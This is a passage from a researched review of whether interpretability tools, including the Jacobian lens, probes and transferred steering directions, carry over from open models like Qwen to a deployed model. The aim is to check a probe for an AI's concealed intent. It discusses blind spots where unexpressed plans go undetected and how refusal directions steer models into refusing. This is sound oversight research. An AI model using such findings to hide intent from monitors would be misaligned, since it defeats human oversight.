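Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping one concept for another had a weak but positive effect on Qwen's reports. Telling Qwen to think about one thing while writing another had moderate success. The multilingual and typo tests replicated. The layers fell into bands, as in the paper, but less cleanly. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate, which Nanda says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

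The most informative result came from prompts like the champagne one. Anthropic says the model first identifies France as an intermediate step, then Paris. A rival explanation is that there is no such step, and the direction for Paris is roughly the direction for France plus a general "capital city" direction. Swapping France for China would then change the answer only because it shifts part of the Paris direction. If so, swapping the answer directly (Paris for Beijing) should work about as well as swapping France for China. In the paper's figure, swapping the intermediate step was significantly more effective in the middle layers, which is a good reason to reject the rival explanation for Claude. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. Over the whole Qwen dataset, he found that swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate".

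Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. He may be right, but until someone tries harder questions, the experiment that ruled out the rival explanation in Claude does not rule it out in Qwen. His replication is also weakest on poetry, arithmetic and multi-step facts, which were among the results he had found most convincing in Anthropic's paper. He does say that he can't explain his other Qwen results as mere manipulation of the next token.

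In his overall assessment of the paper, the reviewer says he suspects that some of the finer details about the J-space have other explanations or do "not generalise between models".

### Eleven experiments on the same model

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, went further on the same Qwen model. They fitted the lens with 1,000 prompts, rewrote all eleven of Anthropic's families of behavioural experiments, and scored each with Anthropic's own measure. Seven of the eleven show how uneven the agreement was:

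| Experiment | Original study | Qwen 3.6 27B (Wang and Reid) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept the model is about to report; the new one reaches its top five | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swap the intermediate step in a two-step question | 54–70% | 52% |
| Swap a concept mid-reasoning; the answer changes to match | 40% | 42% |
| Inject an unrelated concept and ask the model to report it | Reportable | Never |
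| Ask the model to bring an absent concept to mind | Concept appears | About 0 |
| Words from a list that the lens can still find | About 25 | 0.7 |
| Concepts that survive a second task | They survive | 6 of 21 |

The swap results agree well with the original ones. The 42% comes from 192 trials, with a 95% interval of 35 to 49%, which includes the original 40%. The 52% falls just below the original range, but it comes from only 90 trials, and Qwen answered only 63% of those questions correctly without a swap. The last four rows are failures, and Wang and Reid argue that failures like these have different causes.

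Sometimes the open-weight model can't do the task. One example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same few layers repeatedly. When a question made a passage's language relevant, the lens found the language in Huginn's activations more often, as Anthropic's account predicts. But Huginn never answered the question correctly in eight attempts, so a reviewer who looked only at its answers would have missed the effect.

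In other cases the information is probably there but the lens can't extract it, which is how they explain Qwen's score of 0.7 words. Ouro, a looped model with only 2.6 billion parameters, scored 2.4 on the same test, so small models having little memory can't be the reason. When they counted words with a different estimator, Qwen's score rose to 2.0 and Ouro's to 4.9. Because the scores change this much with the estimator, they reflect the counting method at least as much as the model.

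The lens also can't distinguish a concept that the model doesn't hold from one that it holds but isn't using. By definition, it measures how an activation influences the output, so content that isn't currently influencing the output adds nothing to J_l, and the lens maps it to roughly zero. Wang and Reid blame this for the failure to find concepts that the model had merely brought to mind. This is a serious limit for safety claims, because a plan that a model has formed but isn't yet acting on could look the same as no plan.

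A smaller model may also fail for reasons other than weakness, such as how it was trained. Ouro could report injected concepts, ranking them first 31% of the time, whereas Qwen, a model ten times its size, never did. Ouro's developers had trained it to produce readable output at the end of each loop, and Wang and Reid found that the ability was associated with this training rather than with size. They tested only one model of each kind, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

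### Controls that changed the result

*JLence*, a code repository, contains a reproduction on four smaller models (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B). Its developer worked from a blog post, using a single Apple computer, and counted five of six headline findings as reproduced.

One of the five was the France-to-China swap, which should change several facts at once. The effect was strongest on Gemma 9B, where the capital became Beijing, the language Mandarin and the continent Asia. But the developer had included a control question about Germany, which the swap should not have affected. On Gemma 9B, Germany's capital also became Beijing, with a probability of 0.72, because the edit had made the model treat European countries in general as China. The control also failed on Qwen 1.5B but held on Qwen 7B. A reviewer who ran only the France questions would have picked the Gemma result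 as the best of the set.

The sixth finding did not reproduce. Anthropic reported in its announcement that when researchers blocked Claude's J-space, it still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The *JLence* developer removed a J-space of 40 directions from Gemma 9B. Scores fell by 35.6% on multi-step reasoning and only 17.4% on automatic abilities, which looks like Anthropic's result. But removing a random set of directions of the same size lowered reasoning scores nearly as much, by 31.8%, so the reasoning loss may have little to do with the J-space in particular. A defender of the lens could answer that the two removals have different effects, since the random one lowered scores on automatic abilities by 42.9%, far more than removing the J-space did.

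A language test gave a clearer result. In the original experiment, as Dehaene and Naccache describe it, swapping Spanish for French in Claude's J-space made the model identify a Spanish passage as French, but it kept writing in Spanish. On Gemma 9B, the same kind of swap changed both the model's answer and the language it wrote in.

The *JLence* developer suspects that this selectivity needs a larger model and Anthropic's more elaborate way of choosing directions. Wang and Reid used both when they removed ten J-space directions at each point in Qwen 3.6 27B. The model kept 64% of its correct answers, compared with 97% when they removed ten random token directions. This is good evidence that the chosen directions matter in the larger model. However, Wang and Reid didn't test whether automatic abilities survive, and because size and method changed together, the result can't show which made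 the difference.

The J-space doesn't carry every behaviour. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) split activations into a J-space part and a remainder and swapped each separately. Swapping the J-space part left an acceptance rate at 0.450 to 0.467, against a baseline of 0.467, while swapping the remainder cut it to zero. A reviewer who expected the lens to explain that behaviour would have looked in the wrong part of the activation.

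Even a successful swap can be interpreted in more than one way. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours "coherent" features, meaning directions whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across contexts. They argue that this preference explains earlier results without assuming a global workspace. Broad influence is an unsurprising finding if the method selected the directions for it. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with directions from another source. Anthropic did this for arithmetic, using simple differences between average activations, and found the same bands of layers. Nanda thinks this rules out many ways the result could be spurious.

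### The failure on GPT-2

The clearest failure came from a self-described beginner who tried the Jacobian lens on the 124-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. On 60 new prompts, the experimenter compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. The Jacobian lens ranked it higher at 0 of 11 layers in the smaller version and at 1 of 23 in the larger, by a tiny margin. In the early layers of the smaller version, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it in the top 50.

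Two checks make a simple mistake in the calculation unlikely, even though the experimenter writes that they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer, and AI helped write all the code. First, with J_l set to the identity, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly. Second, the experimenter changed the activations slightly, measured the change in the network's output, and compared it with the computed Jacobian. The largest relative error was below one in a million.

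The small sample probably doesn't explain the poor result either. The first lens used only 30 texts, but a second with 150 also performed worse at all 11 layers, and a handful of prompts is usually enough on larger models. The number of initial tokens skipped made more difference. When the experimenter skipped the first 32 tokens of each text instead of none, the average early-layer rank improved from 8,320 to 408. The lens still performed worse at every layer, but this twentyfold change from one setting suggests that the exact size of the gap means little.

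The measure is a bigger problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the logit lens mainly estimates the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens describes how an activation influences the output. Scoring the Jacobian lens on how it ranks the next token therefore tests it on the logit lens's task. Wang and Reid show how misleading this can be with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". At a middle layer of Qwen 3.6 27B, 39 layers before the end, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, yet the lens could still recover Italy, which the riddle never names.

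The experimenter also tried a fairer test, using the tokens one to five places further ahead. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens's readout as an expectation over the model's coming outputs, mostly near ones, so the lens should do well here. But it again did worse than the logit lens, and in the smaller GPT-2 it gave these tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. This counts against the lens more than the first result does. In the larger version the disadvantage grew with distance, which the experimenter takes as a sign that size doesn't help. But the gap was smaller in the larger version at every distance, which could mean that size does help, and two models are too few to decide.

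The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2. The researchers who developed the tuned lens, an earlier improvement on the logit lens, had already noted that the logit lens works reasonably well there. The Jacobian lens's advantage seems to depend on model size. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat it in the middle of Qwen 1.5B on a similar measure, but at layer 19 of Qwen 7B the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's prediction 10.7% of the time, against 2.7% for the logit lens. The gain can be modest even at 7 billion parameters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to find prompts where the model suppressed information it had. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each disagreement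 were equally likely to favour either lens.

The GPT-2 failure is evidence against the broadest methodological claim, that the new lens improves on the old one in any transformer. It is little evidence against the scientific claim, because the experimenter didn't swap concepts or look for intermediate steps. A reviewer also can't infer much from it about a model hundreds of times larger, since the advantage was already shrinking at 1.5 billion parameters.

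### A procedure for the next reproduction

These attempts suggest an order of work for the reviewer who wants to rebuild a developer's probe for concealed intent, or any similar method.

1. Write down the claim and its scope. Before running anything, the reviewer should ask the developer which sizes, families and kinds of post-training the method is meant for, so that nobody can narrow the scope after a failure.

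2. Pick a stand-in within that scope that can do the task. Nanda's team had to write new questions to suit Qwen, and he recommends multi-step questions that the model can answer without written reasoning. Huginn solved only 25 of 90 two-step questions before anyone intervened, so its low swap score of 6% says little about the lens. For the probe, the reviewer first needs a model that conceals things often enough to supply examples.

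3. Fix the success criterion in advance, with numbers. If the true rate is 40%, about 95% of experiments with 192 trials will give a result between 33% and 47%, so a reviewer could declare that range a match. Nanda's association test shows why this helps. The scores looked poor, but he counted it as a success after reading examples and deciding that the dataset, which allowed one correct answer per question, was too strict. He may well be right, though a critic could have used the same freedom to reach the opposite verdict.

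4. Check the code against cases with known answers. For the Jacobian lens these are the identity matrix, the last layer and small nudges to the activations. A failed check can itself be wrong. On Gemma 9B, the *JLence* developer got a 7% error from nudges that were too small for the computer's arithmetic, and 0.5% from larger ones. For a probe, the reviewer can plant an artificial signal of known strength in the activations and see whether the probe finds it, then shuffle the labels and see whether its accuracy drops to chance.

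5. Start with the developer's settings, then change one at a time. Neuronpedia found that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot and work better on fewer layers. On Ouro, Wang and Reid got 38% success at normal strength and 7% at double strength. The standard recipe also failed to read most of Ouro's layers. It showed only punctuation until they fitted a separate lens for each loop. A reviewer who had stopped there would have reported an empty model.

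6. Run a simple baseline and at least one control that should show no effect. The baseline for the lens is the logit lens, and for the probe it is the text-only classifier. Controls include random directions of the same number and size, an unrelated word, and a near neighbour such as Germany. It also pays to read the outputs. The GPT-2 experimenter once kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, and the lens suddenly won at 7 of 11 layers. Its top choices turned out to be the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces, over and over. Common tokens score well on a ranking measure whatever the activation contains.

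7. Vary family and size separately. The Germany control held on Qwen 7B and failed on Gemma 9B, which is both larger and from another family, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Three sizes of Qwen and three of Gemma would be better than six unrelated models. For the Jacobian lens this is now cheap, since Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* adds files for two Qwen models with a *mixture-of-experts* design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Nanda's team even fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips with four prompts, though they didn't check it thoroughly.

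8. Report every run, and look for the cause of each failure before blaming the method. The reviewer can test whether the model does the task at all, try a second way of reading the same activations, and ask whether the method could detect the thing even in principle. Publishing the raw results lets others repeat this work. Wang and Reid released theirs with 232 automatic checks that recompute the figures in their paper, and they marked the four experiments for which they had saved only totals.

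## Do different models share the same internal mechanisms?

The linking assumption between Qwen and the deployed model would be easier to defend if language models tended to develop the same mechanisms regardless of who trained them. Researchers have looked for shared mechanisms among open models, and their findings depend a good deal on what they count as "the same".

### Five kinds of correspondence

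Training starts from random weights. Nothing makes the fifth attention head in layer 3 of one model do the same job as the fifth head in layer 3 of another, even if the two have the same design and training data. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms in different models could still correspond:

- *Functional*: each model has a component that does the same job, wherever it sits. For example, both have a head that attends to the previous token.
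- *Developmental*: the component appears at a similar point in training, such as after the first 2 billion tokens.
- *Positional*: the component is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network.
- *Relational*: the component works with others in the same way. For example, it comes in the layer just after a head that attends to the previous token.
- *Configurational*: the component has the same geometry. For example, its weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights.

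Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum. A probe for concealed intent needs at least that much, meaning that both models represent concealment somehow.

*Induction heads* do well on most of these criteria. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and makes the model more likely to write "Potter" again. It relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Researchers have found this pair in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths, and it develops similarly during training. Trott suggests that induction heads recur because they handle sequences of tokens, which every language model learns to predict, rather than an abstract human concept. Concealed intent is an abstract human concept, so the recurrence of induction heads is only weak evidence that every model represents it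 in the same way.

It is also unclear which models a result on Qwen should generalise to. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and notes that researchers study a few instances without defining the population they are sampling from. That population could be all transformers, all chat assistants, or all models trained with long reinforcement learning. Qwen might be typical of one of these groups and unusual in another.

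### When the same head appears, and where

Trott's Pythia experiment used about the simplest population available, because the models differed only in random seed and size (14 million to 410 million parameters) and had the same training data. Trott ran ten English stories through every model at 16 points in its training. For each head h, the experiment measured the average share of attention that went to the previous token:

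R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head places on token i − 1 when it processes token i. A head with an R_h of 0.9 puts 90% of its attention on the previous token.

These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve with only the training step as input explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score across all the models. Growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads reached higher peak scores.

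Even between seeds of the smallest model, the heads ended up in different layers, layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes the same pattern for the heads that help Pythia 14M interpret ambiguous words. Their timing was steady, but their layer varied markedly.

The models agree best on timing, but timing matters least to the reviewer because the probe runs on fully trained models. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't fully establish even functional correspondence.

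In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-style models of 7 million to 124 million parameters from new seeds, up to 50 times per design. They matched each attention head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Searching every layer for a match raised the scores only slightly. Longer prompts lowered the scores sharply, and even the longest had only 50 tokens, far fewer than most test conversations.

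The residual stream was much more stable across seeds than the heads were. This favours probes and lenses, which read the residual stream, over methods that depend on finding particular heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of one model and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure, though it examined only one of them closely. But all these comparisons are between models with the same design, which should agree more than Qwen and a proprietary model do.

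### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even if one handles images and another text, because they all approach a common statistical model of reality. If so, a large Llama model should resemble a frontier model more than a small Llama model does, which gives the reviewer a reason to choose the largest stand-in available.

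Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in the usual evidence for similarity between models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Many similarity scores rise with the number of entries in a model's activations, even for unrelated models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one model's activation for a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's activation for a caption about a bridge. They repeated the shuffling and the full layer comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

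After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for a measure of nearest neighbours. For example, a researcher could take 1,001 inputs, find the 10 nearest neighbours of each in both models, and count how many the models share. Unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance, since each input has 10 nearest neighbours among the 1,000 other inputs.

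*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links, a *minimum spanning tree*, and measured how many links the models shared. This agreement also tended to rise with model capacity after the correction, but the trend flattened when the models had to agree on distances as well. If the same is true of chat models, conversations that involve concealment may lie close together in both Qwen and the deployed model, but a threshold that works for one need not work for the other. Most of this evidence compares models of different media, such as images and text, so it bears only indirectly on two chat assistants.

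The evidence about circuits is more direct. A *circuit* is a small set of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a behaviour. Trott cites a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes and found that the circuits developed similarly across sizes.

Two published circuits for the same behaviour may also differ mainly because of noise in the searches that found them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used an automated search to extract circuits from five Pythia models under five input conditions. Of the connections unique to one condition, 87 to 93% turned up in only one of three repeated searches, so most of them were probably noise. Of the connections common to all five conditions, 57 to 82% turned up in all three. These common connections alone built up the answer through the layers in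 almost the same way as the full circuit, with a correlation of 0.99 or higher.

Other researchers compare features instead of circuits. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call each direction a *feature* and hope that it has a recognisable meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features track a sentence's meaning across languages. In Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared on average 39% of their combined active features, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The pattern held in the 1B and 12B versions, and broadly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture and a separately trained dictionary.

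Each of these models thus has features that respond to the same meaning in different languages. Karne tested the models separately, so the result does not show that they have the same features. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, points out that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence. Feature 512 in Gemma, for example, has no particular relation to feature 512 in Llama.

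Matching features across models by their labels would be risky. Language models write these labels from examples that activate each feature. In Gemma 3 27B, Karne found that features with labels about content missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as within English. If features in one model can have such gaps, two features labelled "deception" in different models may not detect the same range of deception.

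### The case against

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. On a common similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, pairs of models scored 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models process a problem in similar ways at first but compute the answer differently, which is a problem for a reviewer who wants to detect intent.

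Even the high score for early layers may have little to do with what the models learned. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang found that networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored only 0.612, so sharing the transformer design was enough to produce a high score.

Usama and Chang also asked whether models use the information they share. A probe that predicted from one model's activations whether that model's answer was correct could do the same for other models with 66% accuracy. But when they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it.

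Neither figure is strong. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, and the probe improved on that by only about three percentage points. The 1.5% comes from just five problems, and on a set of 224 problems the figure was 5.5%. If the probe captured only a little of what the models represent about correctness, removing its directions would have had little effect in any case.

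*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) makes the same point more cleanly, because it studies models that process nested brackets, and researchers can calculate exactly what such a model should do. Probes could read from the activations how deeply the brackets were nested, the distances within that structure, and which bracket had to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link that supplied the next bracket to close destroyed it. A depth probe that worked on ten such models would show that all ten contain depth information, but not how any of them solves the task.

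The same circuit can also take very different forms in different models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) disabled attention heads in three Pythia and three Qwen 2.5 models until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. For repeated sequences, which induction heads handle, this took 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six in the Qwen models. On a task that requires keeping track of names, disabling one head was enough in every Qwen model. That head was in layer 23 of the smallest model and in the first layer of the two larger ones.

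A first-layer head may do some early processing that every task needs, rather than track names specifically. In the same two Qwen models, disabling a first-layer head also wrecked factual recall. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found signs of this more widely. In five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, disabling the circuit for one task hurt other tasks about as much as disabling those tasks' own circuits did.

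Li and Subramani also extracted circuits for the same task in the same model with two different methods. The two circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that shared 56%. So if a reviewer and a developer use different methods, the reviewer's circuit from Qwen may not match the developer's circuit from the deployed model, even if the two models work identically.

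### How a 2026 frontier model may differ from a stand-in

So far, researchers have compared only open models, most of them small. A frontier model may differ from these in at least six ways, and researchers have measured the effects on interpretability much more thoroughly for some differences than for others.

| Difference | Has anyone measured its effect? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Yes, up to about 70 billion | Models larger than that |
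| Attention variant | Partly | Two models that differ in nothing else |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Yes, in a comparison of 12 models | Tests of whether a method carries over from ordinary models |
| Quantisation | Yes, feature by feature in two small models | The more careful rounding schemes |
| Long reinforcement learning | Only for short runs, mainly on a small model | Runs of frontier length |
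| Post-training for character | Apparently not | Any direct measurement |

In 2023, researchers at DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis works on larger models by applying it to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh's summary, the standard techniques still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, reports that many circuits are universal across model sizes, but it relies on a 2021 paper, which is too old to cover current models. Usama and Chang offer some reassurance for sizes up to 72 billion parameters. In their main set of smaller models, pairs of models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, by 0.067 on their similarity measure. The gap was nearly the same, 0.062, when they added two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters.

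Venkatesh attributes the contrast between Pythia and Qwen to their different attention designs. In standard attention, every head computes its own keys and values, which determine where it can attend and what it can copy. In *grouped-query attention*, which Qwen 2.5 uses, several heads share keys and values, and this may concentrate a circuit in fewer places. Venkatesh notes that most frontier models use this design or something similar, which would make Qwen a better stand-in for them than Pythia. However, the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison can't separate these causes.

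A mixture-of-experts model chooses among subnetworks called *experts* to process each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well single neurons could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. Neurons in experts did better than those in ordinary models, and the advantage grew as models used a smaller share of their experts for each token. Part of the advantage could arise because Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in the model, which gave mixture-of-experts models more candidates. If the advantage is real, a method that reads neurons might work better on a mixture-of-experts frontier model than on an ordinary stand-in. They did not test probes on the residual stream.

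*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Both the deployed model and its stand-in can be quantised, since companies do it to cut running costs and a reviewer may need it to fit a large stand-in on the available hardware. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compared the features of full-precision and quantised versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text. It counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two versions correlated above 0.9. At 8 bits, 99% of features survived, compared with 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits.

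Ordinary tests can miss this damage. At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better, although 19% of its features had degraded. The features that degraded most were those that never activated strongly. Duan used simple rounding, and more careful schemes may do less damage. The choice of measure also matters. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted neurons that never activate and found little change at either 8 or 4 bits. A reviewer can check this difference by running the probe on Qwen at both precisions.

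In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurement of how reinforcement learning changes a model's features. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems and fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from the whole training run, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. The changes were largest near the output and mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding those features to the original model reproduced around 80% of the gain from training. A probe in the middle layers would probably still work after such a run.

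But when Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, it improved at more than formatting. The share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30% to 41%. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also describes broader changes, with stronger and more varied activations. Frontier developers train on many more kinds of task than mathematics, and results from a short run on a small model may not hold for their models.

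Post-training for character, which gives an assistant particular values and manner, seems to be the only difference nobody has measured directly, though there is some evidence about post-training in general. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews attempts to use a base model's feature dictionary on its chat version. On Mistral 7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary made for the chat model. On the first Gemma 2B, it worked poorly. On newer Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, it was 7 to 8% worse at reconstructing activations, and the features activated in different patterns.

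The effect also depends on where in the conversation the reviewer looks. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to read a text's authorship in six model families, before and after post-training. Probes trained on the base model still worked on the post-trained model while it was reading the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, they worked only partly, and for Gemma 3 4B they did little better than chance on newspaper text. In four of the families, even probes trained on the post-trained model itself did worse at that position than the base model's own probes, on at least one set of texts. A model's intent is more likely to show up where it forms its answer than in the user's text, so post-training may alter the activations that a probe for concealed intent needs.

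## Can a probe or direction found in one model be used in another?

Transferring a probe from Qwen to Llama is a stricter test of whether the two models share a representation than a similarity score is, because the converted probe has to perform a task in Llama. Researchers can then compare it with a probe built for Llama.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran this test on 11 instruction-tuned open models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They built tools in each model (the *source*) and tried them in each of the other ten (the *targets*), for a total of 110 ordered pairs. The source corresponds to a reviewer's stand-in model, and the target to the deployed model.

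### Building a map between two models

Armstrong and colleagues used a linear map to convert directions between residual streams of different widths:

1. They ran both models on the same prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token, at the same relative depth in each model.
2. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the target's activations from the source's. If the rows of X and Y hold the two models' activations, minus their averages, then W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. This is *ridge regression*. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small where the data give little reason for large ones.
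3. They built the tool in the source from labelled examples, as a difference δ between average activations.
4. They computed δW and used the result in the target.

The map W is fitted on unlabeled prompts, so any information in the transferred probe or direction about which requests are harmful or which answers are correct comes only from the labels used with the source model.

Armstrong and colleagues transferred three tools from one model to another. One is the *refusal direction*, which is the average activation on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and they measured how often this happened.

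The *correctness direction* is the average difference, across 50 labelled questions, between the activation for the right answer and those for the wrong answers. To answer a new question, the researchers chose the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. They tested this method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The third tool was a probe that separates positive film reviews from negative ones.

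### Recovery

To score a carried tool, the researchers compared it with the target's own, or *native*, tool. *Recovery* is the carried tool's effect divided by the native tool's effect, with both effects measured from the result without any tool:

recovery = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

For example, Qwen 2.5 7B answers 52% of the ARC questions correctly unaided and 78% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 65% would have a recovery of (65 − 52)/(78 − 52), or 50%. Recovery is negative if the carried tool does worse than no tool.

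The measure makes sense only if the native tool works, so Armstrong and colleagues left out targets where it didn't. That left 10 targets for refusal, 9 for ARC and all 11 for TruthfulQA. High recovery therefore means that a carried tool does about as well as a native tool already known to work. It can't show that a native tool would work in a new model.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
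|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus the tool's own kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| **Controls:** | | | | |
| Random source direction, carried by the ordinary-question map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
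| Random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The first three columns show recovery. For sentiment, the researchers reported accuracy instead. The targets' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy on that task. The large negative figures for ARC arise because choosing answers along a random direction is little better than guessing, and the models do much better than that unaided.

The controls are needed because a push in any direction can disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. Random pushes of the same size caused almost no refusals, so the effect is specific to the direction transferred from the other model.

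Whether the direction transferred depended heavily on the prompts used to build the map. In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama listed the jobs when the map was built from ordinary questions alone, but refused when the map's data also included harmful and harmless requests. Its refusal had the same wording as when the researchers steered it with Llama's own refusal direction.

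Refusal needed few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests added, recovery averaged 102%, and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%. Results on ARC improved more slowly, from 16% with no added questions to 43% with 10 and 88% with 200.

The ARC figures also show that matching the topic of the prompts isn't enough. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the map recovered only 16%. Those prompts contained only the questions, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. A reviewer could make the same mistake with concealed intent by fitting a map on conversations that cover the right subjects but stop before the model answers.

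### Size and family

When the map included the tool's own kind of prompt, refusal recovery averaged 102% both within and across families. Model size made no clear difference either. Recovery was 101% when a direction from Llama 3.2 1B was used in Llama 3.1 70B, and 96% for the reverse transfer. These results are encouraging for a reviewer who can only run a small stand-in, at least for a concept as simple as refusal.

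ARC was an exception. Recovery was at least 86% for every source model with 2.6 billion or more parameters, but it ranged from −25% to 89% for the two smallest. Model family also mattered for ARC when the map was built only from ordinary questions. In that case, recovery was 45% within families and 11% across them.

Post-training was less of an obstacle to transfer than one might expect. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred the TruthfulQA and sentiment tools between instruction-tuned models and four base models, which had only pretraining. When the map was built with suitable prompts, average recovery was 93 to 101% in both directions. Average recovery for ARC was 68 to 88%. They couldn't test refusal because base models don't refuse reliably enough.

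### Why the map's data matter so much

A map can only translate differences that occur in its training data. Mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so the activations they produce hardly vary along the refusal direction. Ridge regression then cannot learn where that direction should go in the target model, and its penalty shrinks the mapped direction to almost nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a *coverage score*, the share of the tool's length that survives the shrinking:

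c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

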